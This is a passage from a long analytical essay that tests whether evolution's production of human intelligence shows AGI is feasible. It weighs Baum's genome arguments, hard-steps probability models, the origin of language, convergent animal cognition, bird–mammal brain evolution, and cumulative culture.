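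The computer scientist Eric Baum argued the opposite in *What Is Thought?* (2004). He estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A genome as long as ours, with about 3 billion letters of four kinds, has around 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences, far too many for evolution to have tried them all. Baum argued that the genome had become organized in a way that helped evolution search. In a well-organized genome, one mutation can change something useful, such as the size of a brain region, without breaking everything else. Some of that organization is much older than nervous systems, so Legg's starting date would leave out earlier evolution that mattered for intelligence.

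According to the biographical note on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, Baum also holds that the genome largely encodes the mind's modules, biases learning in useful directions, and supplies the evaluation functions that guide an animal's decisions.

The human genome is too small to store a wiring diagram of the brain. Its three billion letters can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections between them, and specifying which neuron each connection leads to takes about 37 bits. The full diagram would need about 4 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain. Palermo (2020), in a review of Baum's book, argues that this compression explains why human intelligence is so general. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation to find a very small program,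 and a small program can succeed in so many situations only if it captures regularities in the world.

*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a 2023 preprint, tested whether a description that small can encode ability. It compressed the connection strengths of artificial neural networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, the compressed networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. They were also better at learning new tasks when the original problem was complex. This supports Baum's view that a genome can hold a great deal of useful knowledge, but it doesn't show how long blind evolution would need to find that knowledge.

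Evidence that evolution also improves learning is weaker. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used a computational model to study how selection could shape a network's structure so that it learns faster. The journal assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone described a hunch that evolution may have built many specific goals, or evaluation functions, into different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development. AI developers, by contrast, usually train a system on one mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word.

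If Marblestone is right, engineers may still have work to do on learning rules. But those goals guide a brain's learning, so they probably evolved after neurons did, and Legg can accept them. He disagrees with Baum about the older organization of the genome. That organization matters most to engineers who want to evolve programs by mutation and selection, because they need mutations that are often useful. Engineers who train networks usually calculate which small change to each connection would reduce the error, so they depend much less on lucky mutations. Baum's objection therefore weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms more than the argument from problem difficulty.

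### The last six million years

Whatever separates human brains from those of chimpanzees evolved within about the last six million years, after the two lineages split. The hard-steps model limits how many hard steps could have occurred in such a short time. Suppose there were n in all, and evolution has just completed the last one. The dates of the other n − 1 are then scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, so each has a chance of 6 in 4,400, or about 0.14%, of falling after the split. This gives

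P(another hard step since the split) ≈ (n − 1) × 6/4400

With five hard steps, the probability is about 0.5%, and with ten it is about 1.2%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. Their conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each step is permanent.

The calculation does not show that the change from ape to human was too quick to have been hard, because it assumes that the last hard step has just occurred. The wait for that step began when its prerequisites were in place, which may have been long before there were apes. If any large-brained land animal could have taken the step, many lineages may have failed to do so over hundreds of millions of years before ours succeeded. A hard step can still happen quickly once it begins, just as the last turn of the dials in Hanson's example of the locks takes a moment however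 many dials there are.

The stronger claim is more plausible if only apes could take the step. Apes split from Old World monkeys roughly 25 million years ago, and Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. If a hard step became possible with the first apes and happened at some point in that habitable period, the chance that it happened within the first 25 million years would be only about 2%. If it became possible only after the split from chimpanzees, the chance that it happened within six million years would be about 0.5%. An easy step with an expected time of 10 million years would have about a 45% chance of happening within the same six million years, so a change that fast would be about 80 times as likely if the step was easy.

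But these figures assume that our lineage could have survived for a billion years without the change. If it would instead have died out after about 10 million years on average, a hard step would have had to happen soon or not at all. In the rare cases where it did happen, it would take less than six million years about 45% of the time. For the easy step the figure is 70%, so the odds in its favour shrink from 80:1 to about 1.5:1. If the change was a single-trial step, its speed is no evidence of how improbable it was.

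Given these dates, engineers are unlikely to face a long series of hard problems between ape-level and human-level intelligence. They could still face one, and the dates don't limit how hard it might be.

### Two codes that need their own interpreters

Language is an obvious candidate for that one problem. Prokopenko and colleagues, who consider the genetic code and symbolic language the main obstacles, call a transition an "algorithmic bottleneck" only if it meets three conditions:

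- Symbolic encoding: symbols come to stand for functions, as three-letter sequences in DNA stand for amino acids.
- Interpretive machinery: something reads the symbols and carries out what they specify.
- Recursive closure: the encoded information helps to build, maintain or regulate its own interpreter.

The code specifies the interpreter, and the organism that the interpreter helps to build preserves the code. A lineage gets through the bottleneck when it reaches a stable pair of code and interpreter that maintain each other in this way. For language, the code is words and grammar, and the interpreter is the shared ability to understand them, which people acquire by using language with each other. A transition that lacks one of the three conditions may still be difficult for other reasons.

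Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that such pairs are hard to reach. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which takes two hunters. Suppose a hare is worth 3, a share of a stag is worth 4, and someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If a fraction x of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter who meets partners at random gets 4x on average, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Stag hunting does better than hare hunting only if more than three quarters of the population already hunts stags, and below that level it dies out.

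They combine this game with another in which speakers and listeners benefit from using the same signals but want to spend little effort on them. Reliable signals and joint hunts each make the other more valuable, so a population that has neither gains little from a small improvement in one. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the combined game may have saddle points, which are balanced states that attract a population from some directions and repel it in others, so they think the path to language is narrow. They make a similar argument for the genetic code, where early cells needed a common code while also sharing useful molecules with neighbours that might give nothing back.

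Prokopenko and colleagues did not test this conjecture by simulating either transition in detail, and they acknowledge that a theory based on Earth's history alone may exaggerate the importance of what happened here. They also discuss a scenario that could make language more likely to evolve. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry proposed that early *Homo erectus* scavenged the carcasses of very large animals, which required a group. A signal about a carcass out of sight would have been useful at once, long before grammar existed, and a small band could have adopted it without the rest of the population.

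Evidence from animal communication doesn't show whether language required crossing a threshold or could evolve gradually. Prokopenko and colleagues interpret recently discovered structured signals in birds and whales as signs that these lineages came near the threshold without crossing it. But we would also expect such signals if language can evolve gradually and our ancestors went further.

### Learning a language that already exists

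Engineers do not have to repeat the first of these transitions. A chip designer can plan a set of instructions and the circuits that execute them together, so neither has to work without the other. Engineers have also largely bypassed the origin of language. Language models learn by predicting words in human-written text, which already contains symbols with shared meanings. If the hard part for evolution was establishing a language where none existed, it adds little to the difficulty of AGI as long as developers can use human text.

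Engineers still need a system that can learn a language from examples. Evolution had to produce such a learner too, since chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire full human language. Engineers have now built such learners in language models, although the models train on thousands of times more words than a child hears. The head start that Baum says children get from the genome could explain part of that difference, but children also learn from what they see and do and from people who respond to them.

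The success of language models is therefore evidence about what engineers can do with the products of human evolution, not about how likely evolution was to produce language, so it does not support the non-hard premise. It also does little to support the pure form of the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because a simulated population without access to human text would have to develop its own language. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right, most such populations never would.

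## Intelligence in birds, octopuses, whales and elephants as independent evidence

Under SSA, the abilities of crows and octopuses are evidence about how easily such abilities evolve, because our existence did not depend on them.

The update works as it did for echolocation. If animals roughly as capable as monkeys appear outside the observers' own lineage on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding them on Earth multiplies the odds on the 100% figure by a hundred. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against that figure would still put the odds at 10 to 1 against.

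Several separate cases would be much stronger evidence. Let m be the average number of other lineages that reach this level on a planet with observers. If they do so independently, the chance of finding exactly k of them is

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

Finding one such lineage favours m = 1 over m = 0.01 by about 37 to 1, and finding four favours it by about 37 million to 1. But if all four depended on the same lucky event, they may be little stronger evidence than one. The argument therefore depends on how independently these animals' abilities evolved as well as on how impressive those abilities are.

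The table gives approximate dates and neuron counts. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and, in mammals, includes the cerebral cortex. The counts come from different laboratories and methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 16 billion | 86 billion |
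| Rhesus macaque | 25 million years ago | 1.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 95 million years ago | 37 billion | |
| African elephant | 100 million years ago | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Raven | 300 to 320 million years ago | 1.2 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 300 to 320 million years ago | 1.9 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Common octopus | at least 560 million years ago | no pallium | 0.5 billion |

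### Crows, jays and parrots

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and a vertical tube with a small bucket of food at the bottom. She bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out, though nobody had trained her to. Shulman and Bostrom cite her as an example of intelligence outside the human line. In 2016, however, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild New Caledonian crows bend material when they make tools, so Betty may have applied an existing habit to a new material rather than inventing a solution.

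Ravens do not habitually make tools. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a puzzle box with a stone. They took the box away and later let each bird choose one object from a tray. The ravens usually chose the stone, even when the box did not return until the next day. Johan Lind later used a computer model to show that associative learning could lead to the same choices, because training had already made the stone valuable to the birds.

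The criticism of Betty's hook weakens the evolutionary argument more than the criticism of the raven results does. A hook that came from a specialized habit would be weak evidence that general intelligence evolves easily. Even if ravens choose well because they are powerful associative learners, evolution has still produced a flexible learning system, which is much closer than a specialized habit to what an AI developer wants.

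In 2020, Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor gave six kea, which are New Zealand parrots, a less familiar task. They showed the birds two jars containing different proportions of orange tokens and black tokens, which could be exchanged for food. An experimenter took one token from each jar in a closed fist, and the bird chose a hand. The kea tended to choose the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens. When a barrier made only the top of each jar accessible, they took account of the proportions above it. The sample was small, but it is hard to see what specialized habit would explain the result.

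Claims that birds understand other minds have held up less well. Shulman and Bostrom mention that crows and their relatives use deception to protect their food stores. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton found in 2001 that scrub jays moved their food if another bird had watched them hide it, but only if they had once stolen food. Other studies reported that Eurasian jays adjusted their hiding to what a watching bird could see or wanted to eat. In 2021 Clayton's own group ran five experiments with Eurasian jays, including repeats of those studies, and found little sign that the jays did either.

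### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Earthworms and nematodes descend from it too. Octopuses are the most valuable test because they have the least in common with us of all the animals in the table. Shulman and Bostrom note that octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. About two thirds of their neurons are in the arms, which can carry out many movements with little direction from the brain.

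In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether an octopus could steer an arm by sight. Their transparent maze had three compartments, and the arm had to leave the water on the way, so it couldn't follow the taste of food. Six of the seven octopuses learned to guide an arm by sight to the right compartment.

Field observations are harder to interpret. Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman reported in 2009 that veined octopuses off Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells under their bodies and later hide inside them. Carrying the shells is awkward and gives no protection, so the octopus benefits only when it hides in them. This looks like planning, but it could also be a single inherited behaviour, since hermit crabs also carry their shelters.

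Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported in 1992 that octopuses that had watched a trained octopus attack a red or white ball usually attacked the same colour themselves. This was surprising in an animal that lives alone. A simpler explanation than imitation is that the demonstration drew the watchers' attention to one of the balls. Evidence that octopuses learn well by themselves is much stronger than evidence that they learn from each other.

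### Dolphins, whales and elephants

Louis Herman and colleagues taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of gestures and one made of sounds. In 1984 they reported that the dolphins carried out new combinations of familiar signs, including some where the order mattered. Reversing two signs could change "take the surfboard to the swimmer" into "take the swimmer to the surfboard." Ronald Schusterman and colleagues then trained sea lions to follow similar instructions. They argued that both species had learned rules about which sign follows which, and that this did not require anything like human grammar.

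Paul Manger argued in 2006 that whales and dolphins evolved large brains mainly to produce heat in cold water, rather than to support intelligence. Many specialists rejected this, partly because dolphins behave intelligently. Even so, the pilot whale is a reason not to rely on neuron counts to judge intelligence, because its cortex appears to contain about twice as many neurons as ours. The elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human brain, but almost 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

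Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested cooperation between Asian elephants in 2011. Two elephants had to pull the two ends of one rope at the same time to bring a table of food within reach. If only one pulled, the rope slid out and neither could get the food. When the experimenters released one elephant later than the other, the first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for its partner. One young elephant learned to stand on her end of the rope while her partner pulled. Moti Nissani, however, found signs of more limited understanding. He trained elephants to lift a lid off a bucket to reach food. He then put the lid on the ground beside the open bucket. The elephants often still moved the lid before taking the food, which suggests they had learned the action without understanding why it worked.

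Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the non-human great apes, partly because elephants pass the mirror test. A researcher marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal touches it. In the best-known elephant study, only one of three elephants passed. A 2008 study reported that two of five magpies passed, but Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated it in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has also passed. The test is therefore a poor measure of the kind of intelligence at issue here.

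Even if we discard the mirror tests and the evidence for jays' insight into other birds and octopuses' imitation, every lineage in the table includes good learners that solve unfamiliar problems. The claim that each is as intelligent as an ape is more doubtful. Researchers also chose what to test after seeing what Earth's animals were like, which makes any list of shared abilities look more impressive than if they had fixed the list in advance.

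### Did birds and mammals evolve their circuits separately?

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how far bird and mammal brains share a design. In mammals, a layered cortex handles sensory information in three stages. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), a second integrates them, and a third sends the result out of the cortex. Birds have no layered cortex, but they have similar three-stage circuits built from clusters of neurons. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals may have had such a circuit, or each lineage may have evolved its own.

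Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. They injected embryos with a label for newly formed cells and later located the labelled neurons. In the chick's main circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. In the mouse, they form after other cortical neurons. The last neurons to form in the mouse integrate information, but the last to form at the corresponding level of the chick's brain are not part of the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo, the chick's from one that in mammals mostly produces the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops like the chick's.

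Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits independently. They modelled the developing circuits as growing random networks and found that the bird and mammal orders of development produced similar spontaneous activity. This suggests that similar demands shaped both circuits, although they did not use the model to test whether the circuits could do the same tasks.

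In a companion paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared the genes active in individual brain cells. The preprint describes an atlas of 91,829 cells from adult chickens, with matching data from lizards and mice. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had changed much more, except around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. One group of excitatory neurons in birds resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

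Zaremba and colleagues also found that two regions of the chicken's pallium develop from different parts of the embryo and mostly contain different cells until shortly before hatching. In adults, many neurons in the two regions are so alike that the researchers found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were accessible for use. Because neurons with separate developmental histories can end up nearly identical, similarity between adult cells is weaker evidence of a shared ancestor than it seems.

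The third paper focuses more on what birds and mammals have in common. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained deep-learning models to recognize enhancers, the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells. Inhibitory neurons had very similar enhancers in all the species compared, while excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different. According to VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution*, a chicken sequence activated a gene in mouse neurons, as the models had predicted. Some of the system that controls these genes has therefore survived about 320 million years of separate evolution.

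The disagreement is partly about what should count as inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same region and order. They acknowledge that other biologists regard cells with equivalent gene activity as inherited even if they develop differently. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on the first two papers, says in Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals* that "evolution has found multiple solutions to building complex brains". Later research has not settled the matter. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes the competing models of forebrain evolution as unresolved and emphasizes that cell types can stay much the same while the layout of the brain changes. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization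 within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that biologists still disagree about how many basic divisions of the pallium vertebrates share.

The best reading for the evolutionary argument is that birds and mammals evolved their most complex circuits separately, but from many of the same parts. All three papers also include chickens, which are not considered as clever as crows. Their findings concern the origin of the bird's basic circuit, not the large increase in neurons that came later in crows and parrots.

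### Luck that every lineage could share

Eyes evolved many times, and those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies are built very differently. Yet they all detect light with proteins called opsins, and genes such as PAX6 help control their development. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of these animals already had both. Evolution therefore did part of the work only once, which is easy to miss when counting only the finished eyes. They suggest that the same may be true of intelligence, if some obscure genetic or physiological feature of that wormlike ancestor was both essential to later brains and extremely unlikely to evolve.

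Neurons are the clearest shared inheritance, but vertebrates have more in common. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology* found strong similarities between forebrain cell types in a cichlid fish and those of salamanders, turtles and songbirds. Octopuses lack these forebrain structures, but their brains may have evolved using some of the same genes. The octopus genome, published in 2015, contains 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons recognize each other, which is more than twice as many as mammals have. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited this gene family from a common ancestor and expanded it separately.

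Let q be the chance that a living planet produces an ancestor whose nervous system later evolution can build on, and s the chance that human-level intelligence then follows. The chance that a living planet produces human-level intelligence is then q × s. Observers descend from such an ancestor however small q is, and so do all the other animals on their planet with the same early history. Intelligence in crows and octopuses can therefore raise our estimate of s, but not of q. If q is one in a million, human-level intelligence is rare even if s is close to 1.

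Luck in the common ancestor of humans and octopuses can explain only part of their intelligence, because nematodes and earthworms descend from the same ancestor and never evolved large brains. Much of the evolution towards intelligence came later, and the octopus shows that this happened at least twice. Shulman concludes that no hard step to this level of animal intelligence came much after the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared.

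All these lineages also evolved on the same planet, so we can't learn by comparing them whether Earth's geology or climate was unusually favourable to intelligence. Even if it was, that matters little to engineers building AGI, because they don't have to recreate those conditions.

### Did large brains have to wait for the dinosaurs to die out?

Vertebrates such as crows, elephants, dolphins and humans might also all owe their large brains to one accident, the asteroid impact that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Some people have argued that brain size had stagnated until the impact and began to grow immediately afterwards.

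Fossils support part of this claim. In 2022, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues used scans of fossil skulls to measure the brains of mammals that lived soon after the impact. For about the first 10 million years, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. It increased later, and separately in several groups. Toothed whales evolved much larger brains around 35 million years ago, and early relatives of elephants still had small brains for their size.

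Birds do not fit a sudden change either. Daniel Ksepka and colleagues reported in 2020 that early birds had brains of about the same relative size as their closest dinosaur relatives, and that the exceptionally large brains of crows and parrots evolved well after the asteroid impact. Some small dinosaurs, such as the troodontids, overlapped with living birds in relative brain size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon. Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed this in 2024 because the estimate assumed that the dinosaur's brain filled its skull and was as densely packed with neurons as a bird's.

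The evidence suggests that the largest vertebrate brains, relative to body size, all evolved after the asteroid impact, but it doesn't show that dinosaurs were incapable of evolving large brains. The extinction may have been necessary, or these brains may be part of a long-term trend toward larger brains that would have continued without it. Octopuses can't settle the question because their soft brains rarely fossilize.

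If the extinction was necessary, intelligence could be rare on planets with life, and the vertebrate cases would be less independent than they look. But an asteroid that clears away competitors doesn't solve any problem in designing a brain, so the need for one would be a matter of luck, and among the steps described earlier that engineers can bypass.

### Would a crow's or an octopus's brain scale?

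Intelligence that evolved separately in other animals is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence if those animals' brains cannot be developed much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not carry over easily to other tasks. A crow's brain might use methods that work well for a crow but cannot be improved much beyond that.

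Birds give some reason for optimism about AGI. A raven's brain has 2.2 billion neurons and weighs about 14 grams. At the same density, a brain as heavy as ours would contain around 210 billion neurons, though density usually falls as brains get larger. Flight limits the weight of a bird's head, but engineers don't face that limit. Birds also process vision in stages. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes one region that handles simple features such as colour and orientation, and a later one that recognizes objects and learns complex categories. Mammals have a similar arrangement, and it scaled to larger brains.

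The octopus looks less promising. Its nerve fibres lack myelin, the insulation that lets thin vertebrate fibres carry signals quickly, so they must be thicker, and take up more space, to carry signals faster. Common octopuses also live for only a year or two and don't raise their young. Their short lives limit how much they can gain from learning, but we can infer little from this about the methods their brains use. Nobody has a good way to test those methods at a larger scale.

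### Why only one species reached human level

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This could mean that the last stretch is very hard, or that the first species to complete it prevents others from following.

Shulman and Bostrom take the second possibility, pre-emption, seriously because people have driven many species extinct and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species on a planet usually does this, most observers will find no other species as intelligent as their own there, even if human-level intelligence evolves easily. Pre-emption would be less likely if most intelligent species could not handle tools, but of the animals considered here, only whales and dolphins clearly lack the means to handle them.

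Even if humans did not prevent other species from reaching human-level intelligence, we should not expect many to have reached it yet. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Suppose ten other lineages could reach human level, each taking 20 million years on average. The chance that at least one would have done so during those 300,000 years is only about 14%. If another lineage had been first, it would probably have found itself alone too. The absence of other species at our level is therefore weak evidence that the final stage of evolving human-level intelligence is hard.

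Animal intelligence is also weak evidence that the stretch from chimpanzees to humans was easy. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how one very improbable step could be hidden in that stretch. It imagines a mind with two parts. Selection can readily improve the first part. The second contains most of the difficulty, and animals have only a crude substitute for it. By extraordinary luck, one lineage acquires the difficult part itself, and selection then quickly adapts the easy part to work with it. In that case, crows and elephants would show only that the easy part and the substitute evolve readily. The post offers no biological evidence that the mind is divided this way.

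The dates are weak evidence against the last step to human intelligence being hard, if any large-brained animal could have taken it. Toothed whales have had large brains for about 35 million years, and Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If a hard step became possible 35 million years ago and happened at all, it would have about a 3% chance of happening within those first 35 million years. An easy step with an expected time of 20 million years would have an 83% chance, about 27 times as high.

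The similar calculation for apes was open to the objection that their lineage might soon have died out, leaving less time for the step to occur. That objection is weaker here, because convergent evolution suggests that new large-brained animals would keep appearing. But there may be far fewer candidates than this calculation assumes. Whales cannot make fire, and crows are too small to carry a brain like ours. If the step needed hands and a large body as well as a capable brain, it may have become possible only with the apes, and the objection applies again.

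## Culture or brainpower: what evolution added between apes and humans

To judge which animals could have taken the last step to human intelligence, we need to know what that step was. One possibility is that our ancestors gained more general reasoning power. Another is that they became better at learning from each other, so knowledge could build up over generations until people did things that nobody could have worked out alone. This process is called cumulative culture. If culture made most of the difference, biological evolution produced only part of what we usually mean by human intelligence, while the evolutionary argument assumes that it produced all of it.

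### The case for brainpower

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes some of the drawbacks, including changes to the female pelvis and babies that are premature by the standards of other primates. An adult brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection is very unlikely to have kept enlarging the brain despite these drawbacks unless the increases brought some benefit.

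The growth of the human brain may have required little redesign. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The chimpanzee's cortex has an estimated 6 or 7 billion neurons, less than half the human number. Species with larger brains also do better on at least some tests. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score.

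The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasizes that human brains can do many things they did not evolve to do. Our ancestors chipped stone, carried water and outwitted each other. People with brains shaped by those tasks later mastered the chemistry, metallurgy and physics needed for a nuclear power plant. Chimpanzee brains have nearly all the same machinery, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to an ape's brain, involving relatively few genes, made a huge range of abilities possible at once.

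But people had brains of about the present size for most of the 300,000 years before they built a nuclear reactor, so a better brain was clearly not enough, though it may have been necessary.

### The case for culture

Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study how cultures evolve, argue that individual people are much less clever than their achievements suggest. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites Henrich and Richard McElreath's example of Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across the Australian desert. The explorers had advanced equipment and spent a long time in the desert, but Burke and his deputy William Wills died in 1861 after living partly on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it, and they kept the last member of the party alive. The explorers had the same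 kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge, and could not work it out in time.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as comparing quantities or choosing a tool, and others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orang-utans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes 33% to 36%. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's group concluded the results did not support an explanation based on general intelligence.

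The equal scores on physical tasks are weak evidence for that conclusion. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children's reasoning still had many years to develop. The tasks may also have been too coarse to detect differences in reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes, despite having much smaller brains. Tasks that barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees could easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and humans. The gap on the social tasks is harder to dismiss, although the children had the advantage of being tested by their own species.

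A small improvement in copying could have had large effects. Suppose that each expert in some skill teaches one pupil, who learns it correctly with probability f. The average number of people in the chain before the skill is lost is

1 / (1 − f)

This is 10 people if f is 90%, 20 if it is 95%, and 100 if it is 99%. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland and uses the doubling between 90% and 95% to suggest that culture can become useful quite abruptly.

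If each expert has two pupils and f is below 50%, experts don't replace themselves on average, and the skill eventually dies out. At 55% it has about a one in three chance of lasting indefinitely, and at 60% the chance is better than even. A modest biological change could therefore have taken our ancestors from losing most of their discoveries to keeping many of them. One comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises the fair objection that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so better copying might add skills to a culture gradually rather than suddenly.

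### Skills that no bee or chimpanzee invented

Some researchers think that only humans can copy a technique they could not have invented themselves. They think each chimpanzee in a group that cracks nuts more or less reinvents the technique, once the others have drawn its attention to the nuts and stones. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested this view.

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Zambia with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all. The researchers gave both groups a box that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer and held it open, dropped the ball in and pushed the drawer back. None managed this in three months, though about 75 balls lay near the box at all times. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour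 sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing it succeed at least nine times. The record of who had watched whom explained the order in which they learned much better than independent discovery did. Many never learned, including one that had watched 406 times.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box of sugar water that opened only if they pushed aside a blue tab and then a red one. Three colonies without a demonstrator spent 36 or 72 hours with closed boxes and never opened any. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to temporarily reward the first push as well. Five of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without this extra reward. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while the five bees whose partners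 made two separate pushes all failed. The successful bees may therefore have learned a single movement that is hard to discover, rather than a plan with two steps.

Humans are not the only animals that can learn something they could not have invented, and the ability does not require a large brain, since bumblebees have only about a million neurons. But in both experiments people devised the solution and trained the first animal, so neither experiment shows animals making a series of improvements, each building on the last.

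There is some evidence of that in the wild. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over several generations they migrated farther and got better at reaching fresh grass at higher altitudes. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation follows from social transmission itself and needs no special mental abilities.

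### Cultures that never stop developing

If animals can accumulate culture too, something else must explain why theirs has remained so limited. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways in which parents influence their offspring without changing their genes: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are used, and the direct effect of a parent's condition or behaviour. They concluded that human culture is distinguished by being open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new things without levelling off, and that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to it.

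In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that people can handle long procedures made of goals within goals. Making breakfast for his sons, for example, involves fetching the pots, adding ingredients in the right order, and stirring until the mixture is thick enough, and each of these has its own steps. If animals can't imagine such sequences, their culture will run out of new techniques, however accurately they copy one another. This is still a hypothesis. If it is right, part of the human advantage comes from individual brainpower, because planning with subgoals would help even a person living alone.

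Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers a different explanation. He distinguishes improving a technique that uses familiar natural effects from discovering new effects to use. Archers can improve a bow only so far, but the discovery of gunpowder made a new series of improvements possible. He argues that human culture remains open-ended mainly because people discover new effects, and that better copying alone would not be enough.

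### Group size and the case of Tasmania

If capability accumulates in populations, larger populations should accumulate more. Henrich modelled this in 2004. Each of N people tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary by an amount β, so occasionally someone does better than the original. The average change in skill per generation is then

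−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

A group needs about 620 people to maintain the skill if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β. A smaller group will gradually lose the skill, even if its members are just as intelligent.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. The archaeologist Rhys Jones had argued that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish but gave up both several thousand years ago. Henrich attributed these losses to the small size of the isolated population. Critics, including Dwight Read and Krist Vaesen, reply that we know little about past population sizes. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to stop fishing if other food yielded more for the same effort, and among hunter-gatherers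 elsewhere, the risk of food shortages often predicts the range of tools better than population size does.

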